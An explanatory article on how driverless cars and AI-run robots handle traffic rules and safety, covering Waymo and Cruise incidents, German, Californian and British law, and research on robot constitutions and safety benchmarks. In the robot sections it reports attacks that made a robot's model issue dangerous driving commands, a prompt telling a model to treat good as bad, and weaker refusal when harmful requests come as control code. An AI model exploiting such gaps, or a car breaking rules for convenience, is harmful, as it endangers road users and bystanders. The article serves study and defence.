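Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six cases, all in Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs closing the ramps and drove past them. In the other seven, all in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, the cars drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane.

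Waymo wrote that in the Bay Area cases the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. The fix is better perception if a car did not recognise the closure, but a different ranking of priorities if it recognised the closure and moved in anyway to get away from another hazard. The second case involves the same kind of trade-off as the earlier double yellow line example, except that there may be workers on foot behind the cones.

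Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher against other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The company also made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

Despite the repair, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In one incident, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the eleven incidents.

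On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The department told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the new incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents of 18 May. On the day of the order, Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

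Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". One could also object that the ban may do more harm than good, since some passengers will instead travel in cars driven by people, which crash more often by Waymo's figures. But those figures are averages over all its driverless passenger miles, so they don't show how safe the cars are in a coned-off lane, where they have spent very little time and a single mistake could kill a road worker. The order lasts until Waymo can demonstrate that it has corrected the fault, and Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

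In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks why Waymo struggles to make such repairs work, and whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained system does most of the driving, is to blame. Nothing in Waymo's recall reports answers this. But if a learned system contains no separate ranking of hazards, engineers can't move construction zones up a list. They have to retrain the system and test whether the priority has changed.

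### A police traffic break

The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind California Highway Patrol cars running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and a gap opens in the traffic ahead. This gives crews time to clear debris or a crash. The robotaxi tried to get past, driving briefly on the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it.

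Hogan thinks driving is social behaviour as well as a matter of rules. Hogan was also confused by a first traffic break, but assumed that an officer weaving with flashing lights did not want to be passed, and stayed behind. Hogan was not following any published rule. The robotaxi's software may not have covered this situation, in which case it treated the patrol cars as slow traffic.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Drivers are not normally allowed to overtake on the shoulder, so the car also broke an existing rule. It may have recognised the flashing lights but given too much priority to its own progress, or it may have failed to interpret the lights. Waymo has not said publicly which.

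On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and the other over how they handle junctions where a person directs traffic, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. At the junctions, cars had not stayed stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already fixed this with new software, but its only remedy so far for the closed lanes is to keep its cars off freeways.

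An instruction such as "obey the officer" is harder to follow than it looks when the officer uses hand signals. Hogan asks what the car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer at all. A car that obeys anyone who waves is easy to misuse, but one that requires proof will stay stopped at the junction when a real officer waves it on.

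### Tickets for stopping in the wrong place

San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and 17 July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008. The local news site Gazetteer SF obtained the figures from the city, and Herger (2026) breaks them down in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*. The company had received 589 tickets in 2024. The rate rose from about 11 a day in 2025 to 21 a day in 2026, partly because the fleet was growing.

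The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in a space reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Others included double parking, obstructing traffic and blocking bike lanes. More than one ticket in nine came from just two addresses, one near Fisherman's Wharf with 577 tickets and another two blocks away with 369.

The clusters of tickets suggest that the software regularly allows stops in the same forbidden places because passengers want to be picked up there. If the cars were misreading kerb markings at random, they would collect tickets all over the city. However, a map error at one address or a parking officer who often patrols one street would also produce a cluster.

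If the cars are weighing the rule against convenience, the fines may be too low to change the result. The average ticket is about $115. If one illegal stop in 200 led to a ticket, the expected fine would be about 58 cents per stop, which is less than many passengers would pay to avoid walking round the corner. A planner that counted the fine as the only penalty would stop illegally nearly every time. It would also ignore the risk to cyclists who have to swerve into traffic to get around a robotaxi in the bike lane.

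Herger defends the cars by arguing that legal stopping places are extremely scarce in San Francisco, that the cars are only waiting for passengers, and that the city gives much of its kerb to private cars that stand unused most of the time. This is a good argument for more loading zones but a weaker defence of blocking a bike lane, because a healthy passenger can walk a hundred metres. For a passenger who can't walk that far, a brief stop in an empty tour-bus bay seems easy to justify, but a parking ticket doesn't record who was getting in. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that Waymo pays its citations through a city programme for fleets and that the company says it is working on its parking.

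### A car that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

The most serious injury in these cases involved a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her, then stopped.

Its software then misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Cruise wrote in its November 2023 recall report that the car responded by trying to pull over out of traffic. It drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman trapped underneath, and she was severely injured.

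Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal-risk condition. After a minor collision in moving traffic, it protects the passengers and the drivers behind. In this case the car had misread the scene, and it dragged the pedestrian as it pulled over. A car without this procedure that stopped and stayed where it was would have hurt her less. Cruise later changed its cars to remain stationary after a collision of this kind.

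The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October 2023, before the recall. It said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information, so the suspension was based on more than the manoeuvre.

### Rules that might have helped

A written rule can change what a car does only if the car recognises the situation the rule applies to. The following rules are illustrative, and nobody has tested them on these incidents.

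| Incident | A rule that might have prevented it | What the car has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Stay stopped while the stop arm is out, even if the bus seems to be waiting for you | The stop arm |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | The same, and do not leave on one person's word if the cameras disagree | The stop arm, against a human answer |
| Closed freeway lanes | Never enter a closed lane to avoid a lesser hazard | That cones or signs close the lane |
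| Police traffic break | Do not pass a police car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights on | The lights and the weaving |
| Parking | Do not block a bike lane for the passenger's convenience | The bike lane |
| Cruise, October 2023 | After any collision, stay still until a person confirms that nobody is under the car | That a collision has happened |

The first rule would probably have worked. In the autumn cases that led to the recall, the cars had typically slowed or stopped for the bus before driving on, so they had recognised it. Waymo's repair amounts to the same rule. The parking rule would also be fairly easy to apply, since maps show bike lanes and reserved bays.

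The Cruise rule has a different advantage. The software misclassified the collision that night but detected that one had occurred, so a rule that applied to every collision would have worked where one that depended on recognising a trapped person would have failed. However, cars would also stay stopped in traffic after minor scrapes, with some risk that another vehicle hits them. That risk seems worth taking at low speed on a city street, but not on a freeway at night.

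In Phoenix, the cars missed the signs, so even a top-ranked rule about closed lanes could not have helped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, a Waymo car might detect a lane that could be too deeply flooded to cross, and slow down without stopping. In this case, a strict rule to stop short of such water could have helped, because the car had some of the information it needed.

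When a company can't trust its cars to recognise a situation, it can fall back on a rule that depends on something easier to detect. For example, a car can always tell from its map whether it is on a freeway. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the times when children usually travel to and from school, a rule that depends on a clock, which is more reliable than a bus detector. Such rules give up a lot of useful driving to prevent a few bad decisions. They make most sense as a stopgap, which is how Waymo describes its pause on freeway driving.

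Most of these rules are already law, and the laws have moral reasons behind them. Legislators made drivers stop for school buses so that children could cross safely. An engineer who knows only the legal rules can't tell which to put first when two conflict. A reviewer thinking about the children would have caught a mistake like ranking a duty to make way for buses above a duty to wait for children, but only if they had considered that combination beforehand. The fault appeared only after a change to a different part of the software.

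### German law: stop, propose and wait for approval

The incidents so far concern cars that broke rules without a good reason. A legal system also has to decide what a driverless car should do when it does have one, such as the van that blocks the lane beside a solid line. Germany answered this in 2021, in section 1e of its Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz). A car with an autonomous driving function must comply with traffic rules on its own, and paragraph 2 sets out what happens when it can't:

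- If the car could continue its journey only by breaking road traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal-risk condition.
- It must then propose possible manoeuvres for continuing to its technical supervisor, and send data that lets the supervisor judge the situation and decide whether to approve one.
- If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, the car must not carry it out and must enter a minimal-risk condition instead.

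Section 1d defines the technical supervisor as a human being who can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres during operation. In a minimal-risk condition, as the section defines it, the car has stopped in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on. Under section 1f, the supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if it doesn't endanger road safety.

The German car would therefore stop behind the double-parked van, put on its hazard lights and propose crossing the line. The supervisor would look at the images and approve or refuse. The car never weighs the traffic rule against the delay, because the law gives that judgement to a person. The rule is a hard constraint on the car, with a procedure for when it leaves the car stuck.

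The procedure does not cover every justified exception. On the trip to the hospital, the car can lawfully continue by the slower route, so it has no occasion under section 1e to propose the forbidden shortcut. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, there is no time to ask anybody, and section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give the protection of human life the highest priority, and if it must endanger one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law thus comes close to fixing the highest-priority rules of a rulebook and leaves the rest to the manufacturer.

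The German rule is based on the assumption that stopping is safe while a human considers what to do. The definition leaves some room for judgement because it requires the safest possible place, but the car may have to drive to get there, and driving was the mistake in the Cruise case. A stationary car can also obstruct an ambulance, as the stalled car in Austin reportedly did.

The German arrangement also assumes that the human will judge well. The remote assistant in Michigan answered a single question about a bus incorrectly. The German arrangement differs somewhat, because the Michigan assistant supplied a fact rather than approving a proposed manoeuvre, and a German car would also have to refuse a manoeuvre that endangered people. But the Waymo car sent its question because its software could not confidently identify what was in front of it, and a car in that position can't reliably use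 its own assessment of the danger to check the human's reply.

Supervisors could become careless if most requests are harmless. Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,500 met a blocked lane twice a day and every request took one minute. Supervisors would spend 150 hours a day on 9,000 requests, which is about 19 full shifts and affordable. But a supervisor who has already approved 400 safe crossings in a shift may not check the next one carefully, even if it is on a bend.

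### California: a notice after the event

California mostly deals with rule-breaking after it happens. An ordinary traffic ticket goes to the driver, so police had no one to ticket when a car had no driver. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a Notice of AV Noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks the state's Vehicle Code or local traffic law. Maxwell's examples include running a red light, failing to yield to pedestrians and entering an active emergency scene. The manufacturer must report each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer requests a priority review because the car's behaviour was dangerous.

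The rules also require companies to staff a telephone line on which first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. During an emergency, local officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed, service area and operating conditions.

These rules do not list good reasons for a car to break the law. If it crosses a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist, the company has to rely on the exceptions and defences that Gerdes and his co-authors find in ordinary traffic law. This keeps the same law for everybody on the road, but the company learns only later whether an official accepts its reason.

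Enforcement after the event works only if it hurts the company's business. Waymo could absorb almost a million dollars in parking fines, and its rate of tickets kept rising. The freeway order took away a category of trips, and the company filed a recall within nine days. The effect of a written notice lies somewhere between the two, depending on what the DMV does with it. Notices could be useful even without a fine, because a regulator who sees 30 similar reports from different cities can recognise a software fault that may not be apparent to an officer who sees one odd manoeuvre.

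### Britain: an acceptably low risk of breaking the law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for the car as a whole. To pass its self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously both safely and legally. Section 1 defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". An infraction is, broadly, something that would be an offence if a person were driving.

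The Act therefore does not require perfect obedience to traffic rules. It also requires ministers to consult on and then draw up a statement of safety principles. These must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. A company that puts an authorised vehicle on the road remains responsible for how the vehicle drives, and regulators can order the company to correct faults or pay a penalty.

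Careful and competent drivers are a demanding standard for robotaxis. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin, so a standard based on the drivers nearby would have excused the robotaxi, even though no careful driver would have passed the bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided on the 2025 recall.

However, a standard for the whole system is little help in judging any single choice. Suppose a car commits one infraction in every 10,000 miles. That rate is the same whether the car crosses a line to give a cyclist room or drives past a school bus's stop arm, so the regulator also has to consider the kind of infraction and who bears the risk. Under the "acceptably low" standard, officials must make the hard decision. That is defensible in a new field, where Parliament could easily have set the wrong number,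 but a designer who needs to know now whether the car may cross the line can't find out from the Act.

The Act became law in May 2024, but the full system is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government announced that it would bring forward pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver to spring 2026, and planned to implement the rest of the Act in the second half of 2027. Until then, the British standard will have no record comparable to California's.

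### Exceptions to traffic rules, or a formula instead

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an expert group that advised the European Commission treated traffic rules as a means to road safety, not an end in themselves, and said that safety may sometimes require a car to break one. The group's fourth recommendation therefore asks policymakers and researchers to consider changing the rule, defining when an automated car may depart from it, or having the car hand over control to a human who can decide to break it.

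A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel can't hand control to a driver, although a remote supervisor can take the driver's place, as in Germany. The recommendation also doesn't say which exceptions are justified. And many traffic rules serve purposes other than safety. A robotaxi that waits in an empty tour-bus bay may endanger no one, but the city reserved the bay to share out scarce space. If only safety counted, the car could ignore the reservation whenever the street was quiet.

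Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, respond to this recommendation with a more radical proposal. After examining two kinds of rule-breaking, speeding and mounting the pavement, they argue that existing traffic rules don't suit automated cars but that writing new rules just for them would be a mistake. They propose that governments instead define ethical goal functions, with input from citizens and others affected. Such a function scores the expected results of a car's behaviour, and developers design the car to achieve the best score under uncertainty. Regions could choose different functions and revise them with experience. Manufacturers could still give their cars different characters within the function's limits.

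A goal function set by a public body avoids the need to foresee every exception. Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi in a narrow street. A rule against driving on the pavement would keep the taxi where it is unless someone had written an exception for ambulances. Fire engines would need another exception, and protecting pedestrians would need a further condition. With a goal function, the taxi would weigh the ambulance's delay against the chance of hitting someone on the pavement, and would move if the pavement was clear. The public body would also decide the trade-offs, which stay private when a company writes the cost function.

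The objections to a single weighted formula apply here too, even if a government chooses the weights. Suppose a car is waiting behind a school bus and its formula includes travel time. If the passenger's time is valued at $20 an hour, a 30-second wait costs 17 cents. If a death is valued at $10 million and the car estimates a one in 100 million chance of killing a child by passing slowly, the expected harm is 10 cents. Because that is less than the cost of waiting, the car passes the bus.

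A government could respond by raising the weight on death, but the car's decision would still depend on its estimate of the risk. That estimate is most likely to be wrong when a child is hidden behind the bus, which is why the law requires drivers to wait regardless of how risky they think passing would be. In its 2025 recall report, Waymo pointed out that the sensors that detect people were fully functional while its cars drove past stopped buses. Working sensors are a reason to estimate a low risk, but they would not reassure a parent who relies on every car stopping.

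Children and bus drivers have to predict what the car will do. They can learn that cars stop when a school bus extends its stop arm, but they couldn't predict a car that decides whether to stop using a function of the passenger's hurry and the software's confidence. After a crash, a court could read that function but would still have to reconstruct the probabilities the car had used.

A goal function could work better for choices without a clear rule, such as how much room to leave beside a parked car or how much to slow down near a playground. For the school bus, the government could add a hard constraint that the car must stay stopped while the stop arm is out, but that would itself be a new rule for automated cars. Without the constraint, the prediction error of autumn 2025 would have pushed the score further in the wrong direction, because the function would have counted the time of everyone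 on a bus that seemed to be held up as a reason to drive on.

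## Robots that learn acceptable behaviour from data

A traffic rule and a government's goal function both require somebody to write down in advance what matters. The driver who stayed behind the weaving patrol cars had no written guidance and relied on years of experience of how people behave around police. Many robot developers try to give their machines similar experience by training them on data.

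### Copying, rewarding and asking

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task, for example by driving a car or steering a robot arm, while a computer records the sensor data and the person's actions. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the person's action from the sensor data, and the robot carries out the predicted action. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A robot trained on demonstrations can learn considerate behaviour that nobody thought to write down, such as giving a wobbling cyclist extra room.

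A robot that learns from data can also learn bad behaviour. A car trained on recordings of the Austin street where the Waymo car and five other vehicles passed the school bus might learn to do the same.

Good demonstrations alone do not teach robots acceptable behaviour either. *HazardArena* (2026) tests robots on pairs of tasks that need the same movements in the same layout, but only one task in each pair is safe. (An illustrative pair would be pouring water into a child's cup and pouring bleach into it.) Robots trained further on only safe demonstrations became more skilful without learning when not to act, so they could also become better at the unsafe task. As remedies, the researchers tried adding demonstrations of refusal to the training data and having a separate model check the robot while it works.

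In reinforcement learning, engineers give the robot a reward function, a formula that scores its actions. The robot tries many actions, usually in simulation, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kuzmenko and Shvai's robots learned to refuse dangerous orders this way. If nobody can write a suitable reward function, inverse reinforcement learning estimates one from demonstrations by looking for a function that would make the demonstrator's choices the best. The robot can then apply that function in situations that nobody demonstrated.

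A reward lets a robot accept harm in exchange for success, as a cost function does. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found in their review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, that changing the reward is still the most common way to make such robots behave ethically. Most of the tests they reviewed were small. One used a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong, and another used a game in which agents should put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. Research teams rarely used the same test and generally compared their methods with learners that had no ethics, so it is hard to tell from the results which method works best.

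The reward used to train a robot can come from a written text. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and text, scores each step of a simulated household robot's run against a safety rubric. Anyone can read the rubric, but the trained robot runs on a neural network shaped by the scores, so reading the rubric won't show how well the robot learned it.

A robot can also query a language model while it works. Software sends the model a camera image, a description of the situation and the proposed action, and the model classifies the action as acceptable or unacceptable. The robot then goes ahead or refuses. Here the model assesses each case directly, whereas in Principles2Plan a language model drafts rules that a person then checks. The model can often recognise hazards that no engineer listed, such as a soft toy on a hot stove or peanuts for someone with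 a nut allergy. Both examples come from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025).

### Google DeepMind's robot constitutions

Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested whether written principles improve a model's judgement. A robot constitution is a list of rules in plain English that the software puts in front of every question to the model. Asimov's three laws can serve as one, but the researchers generated most of theirs automatically:

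1. They start with a real picture of a home or office.
2. A vision-language model suggests a change that makes the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes the change.
3. The model invents situations for the new picture, writes good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones.
4. Software merges the rules into a constitution, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones.
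5. A language model looks for a case that a rule handles badly, amends the rule, and repeats the process.

Asimov's first law could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. An amendment about minimising harm would allow the surgery.

The same process produced questions for the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on hospital injury reports. A model's score is the share of instructions on which its verdict matches people's. The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro both normally and with a prompt to treat good as bad while still obeying any constitution.

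| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two lines based on a "good person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure is the 84.3% in the last row. More than nine-tenths of the improvement over having no constitution comes from the swapped tests, where a model without a constitution had no instruction to follow except to be bad. These tests are a good measure of how well a constitution protects against a corrupted model. In normal use, the 128 rules raised the score by only 4 points.

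That comparison is itself uneven, because the model was asked different questions with and without a constitution. The researchers asked whether an instruction was undesirable when there was no constitution, and whether it violated the constitution when there was one. They acknowledge that the first question is more ambiguous. They also tried 339 constitutions, so the best one's lead is probably partly luck.

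The two-line constitution did best in normal use, but it relies on the model's own idea of a good person, which the swapped prompt targets. A specific rule such as "do not exit the fenced area" leaves less to interpret. Amendments improved some constitutions and worsened others. Five rounds raised the average for a set of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but Asimov's laws did worse on both tests after ten. Amending tends to make rules longer and more general, which helps rules that are too narrow but can make broad ones vague.

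In a live video test, the model allowed cutting a banana with a knife but not cutting a hand, citing entry 29 of its constitution, "I should avoid harming living things". On another occasion it rejected cutting the banana, which it classified as a fragile item under entry 35, and cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Rejecting the banana is absurd, but an engineer can see which rule to rewrite because the model cited it. Sermanet and colleagues regard the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

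They also had a second model check seven dangerous driving commands, such as ignoring a stop sign, that attackers had made a robot's main model produce. The second model caught all seven with several of the constitutions, and also with no constitution, as long as the prompt made it reason in steps and reminded it that the situation was real. Since every command was dangerous, a checker that rejected everything would have got the same score.

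### From judging an action to performing one

The benchmark's successors test skills closer to those a working robot needs. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0. Given a short written scenario, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. A robot mostly has to work from what its cameras show, and the models did worse at recognising danger in video, by 40% for GPT-5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.1.

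Another part of the test gave models a written rule and a picture. Given the rule that a robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, for example, a model had to point to the objects the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of answers broke the rule, even though the rules were short, explicit and supplied with the picture. A robot in an ordinary kitchen would make fewer mistakes, because every test picture contained at least one forbidden object.

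Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 more examples, which taught it to list the objects and check each one against the rule before answering. It broke the rules less often than any of the other models. The written rule had not been enough without training to apply it.

Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Parada announced ASIMOV-Agentic in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests a model that directs a robot's other software. The model should refuse unsafe commands, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new model stops a humanoid robot when someone is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear, and that it follows safety instructions better than its predecessor and other leading models. Neither announcement compares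 the model with and without a constitution, so they don't show how much written principles contributed.

A good benchmark score also doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site, as *ARC* (2026) points out. In its official description of *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. That would exclude the hospital courier carrying blood and every car discussed so far.

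Models also behave differently when they control a robot than when they talk about one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI in physical machines, reports a simulation study in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when a user made the request in text, but only 25% when they wrote the robot's control program. They refused 18–19% when they commanded the arm's position or joints directly. A plausible explanation is that developers train models to refuse mainly in conversation, and that this training carries over poorly to lists of joint angles. A language model's good judgement in conversation is therefore weak evidence of how it will control a robot.

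Robots that complete their task can still do harm along the way. The survey reports that tabletop robots with success rates above 90% behaved unsafely in 18–28% of runs on *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026). In one of the benchmark's examples, a robot finishes its job but moves an unrelated object and leaves it out of place, much as the delivery robot did with the neighbour's walking frame. Newer models still call for caution. *LEASH* (2026), which presents a safety layer for robots run by general-purpose models, excluded GPT-6 Luna from its physical tests because the model had moved the arm unpredictably.

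### Ethics as a condition on the task

If a robot can recognise a rule and still break it, engineers can enforce the rule in a separate part of the software. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, gave this idea a simple form, before language models were running robots:

maximise V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

A policy π specifies what the robot does in every state. V^π is the task reward the robot can expect from following it, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies a chosen moral principle. The principle is a hard constraint, so the robot uses the best policy that satisfies it. If no policy does, the developer has to reconsider the design.

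The researchers tested this on a simulated car that chooses its roads and speeds in a small city. The car has a 20% chance of finding heavy pedestrian traffic on a road. They compared each policy with that of a car with no moral principle. The loss in task performance, which they called the "price of morality", is mostly extra travel time in this test.

| Moral principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
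|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Also go slower than the limit among many pedestrians | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Keep the expected penalty for neglected duties to 9 or less | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Do only what a cautious driver has done | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| The same, with a driver who also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

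The second and fourth rows are identical, so in a city this simple, copying a cautious driver amounts to following two written rules. The two approaches would differ on real streets, because the car would soon reach a situation that no demonstrator had met and, under this version of imitation, would have no permitted action.

In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics, none with experience in ethics, programmed the car to meet the same moral requirements in two ways. The car was never to speed among many pedestrians. On average, it could commit at most one lesser violation per trip, either speeding in light pedestrian traffic or driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. When the experts stated these requirements as a separate moral principle, all seven produced a policy that was as fast as the requirements allowed. When they adjusted the reward instead, most of the policies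 either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow. Programming the separate principle also took less time, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45 for adjusting the reward.

This supports keeping ethics separate from the task, but seven people is a very small sample. The task also suited the method, because the requirement to limit the average number of lapses closely matches the framework's limit on expected penalties. The experts received the moral requirements ready-made, so the study tested their ability to encode an ethical decision, not to make one.

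All seven successful policies committed exactly one lapse, the most they were allowed. The planner plans lapses up to the limit to save time, even if the developer meant the limit as a margin for accidents. Svegliato and colleagues also warn that compliance depends on an accurate model. If the car's ethics covers pedestrians but not wildlife, they want this disclosed in the owner's manual.

### Legal reasoning over a learned world model

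Their car was given an accurate description of its city, whereas most robots must work out what is around them from camera images. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combined written rules with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. In the simulation, a robot arm has to push a 9 cm cube from one outer cell of a nine-cell grid to the opposite one, but the centre cell is off limits. Each cell is about 13 cm wide.

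The system chooses each push in four steps:

1. The planner proposes short sequences of pushes, and the world model predicts the scene after each push.
2. Two small trained networks, called probes, turn the model's internal numbers into facts, namely the cube's position and the colour of a sign.
3. A legal reasoner applies the written rules to those facts and works out what is forbidden, permitted or required.
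4. The planner discards pushes that it predicts will break the law, and the arm makes the first push of the best remaining sequence. The process then starts again.

The rules are defeasible, so one can override another. A green sign, for example, lifts the ban on the centre cell. A yellow sign requires the robot to take the cube to a check-in cell first, where the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre and red if it hasn't. A red sign makes the robot stop. If the cube is in the centre illegally, another rule requires the robot to move it out.

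Waldner and colleagues compared three versions over 400 runs each. One ignored the law, one discarded illegal pushes, and one counted each violation as 6.7 cm of extra distance from the goal. The last two columns show how often the cube complied with the centre-cell rule, depending on whether "in the cell" means that the cube's midpoint is inside or that any part of it is.

| Version | Reached the goal | Obeyed, judged by midpoint | Obeyed, judged by whole cube |
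|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| Penalty for violations | 95.8% | 55.7% | 44.8% |
| Discards illegal pushes | 66.2% | 94.8% | 65.5% |

The rules changed the robot's behaviour. The version that discards illegal pushes reached the goal less often, mainly because a violation turned the sign red and stopped the robot. This version also used the exception as intended, taking 53.5% of its chances to move the cube into the centre when the sign permitted entry and 7.4% when entry was forbidden.

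Most of the remaining violations came from errors in the learned part's position predictions. The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 cm on average, almost a quarter of a cell, and by at least 19 cm, more than a whole cell, in the worst 1% of cases. When the position was wrong, the reasoner could apply the rules correctly and still approve a push that broke them. The robot obeyed the full set of rules in 93% of runs with true positions from the simulator, but in only 64.7% with predicted positions. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised the latter figure to 88.7%, and the robot also reached the goal more often.

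Errors also caused false alarms. The duty to leave the centre applied 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't in the centre. The robot then interrupted its work to correct a violation that hadn't happened, and a count of violations would not include these interruptions.

The last two columns of the table differ by 29 percentage points because they define "in the cell" differently. Both score the same runs, so perception doesn't explain the difference. A traffic engineer has to make a similar decision about whether a car has crossed the double yellow line when its mirror is over the line but its wheels are not. Lawmakers seldom specify such details, so a programmer may end up deciding them.

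In a second experiment, the researchers added a rule during each run that required the robot to return the cube to its starting cell. In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the centre when the rule took effect, usually because a green sign had allowed it there. The robot had moved it out by the next step in 114 of those 152 runs. Across all 400 runs, it returned the cube to the starting cell in 329. The robot needed no retraining. Legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push, so the slowness came from planning. But these results come from one simulated arm and a cube that couldn't rotate, and the sign responded to the cube's true position, whereas a robot among people would have to get far more facts right.

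### What people can inspect and correct

Unlike a robot trained only by imitation, Waldner and colleagues' system logs each legal decision with the rule and facts behind it. An engineer can compare the log with what happened to tell whether the robot reasoned badly or misjudged the cube's position.

Even written rules can be hard to inspect. The best-scoring robot constitution has about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and nobody could reliably spot a conflict between two of its amendments. Sermanet and colleagues consider it too slow for practical use and suggest a 32-rule constitution instead, which is 24 times shorter and averaged 82.3%.

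Rules that only block actions also miss some dangers. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) observes that such safeguards catch explicit hazards but abandon the task, and that they struggle when a harmless order becomes dangerous while the robot carries it out. A robot heating soup may need to turn off the stove before it fetches a bowl, and a ban on dangerous orders won't make it do so. Learned judgement could help, but it requires more than good perception. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models that were good at perceiving a scene still refused almost no hazardous instructions.

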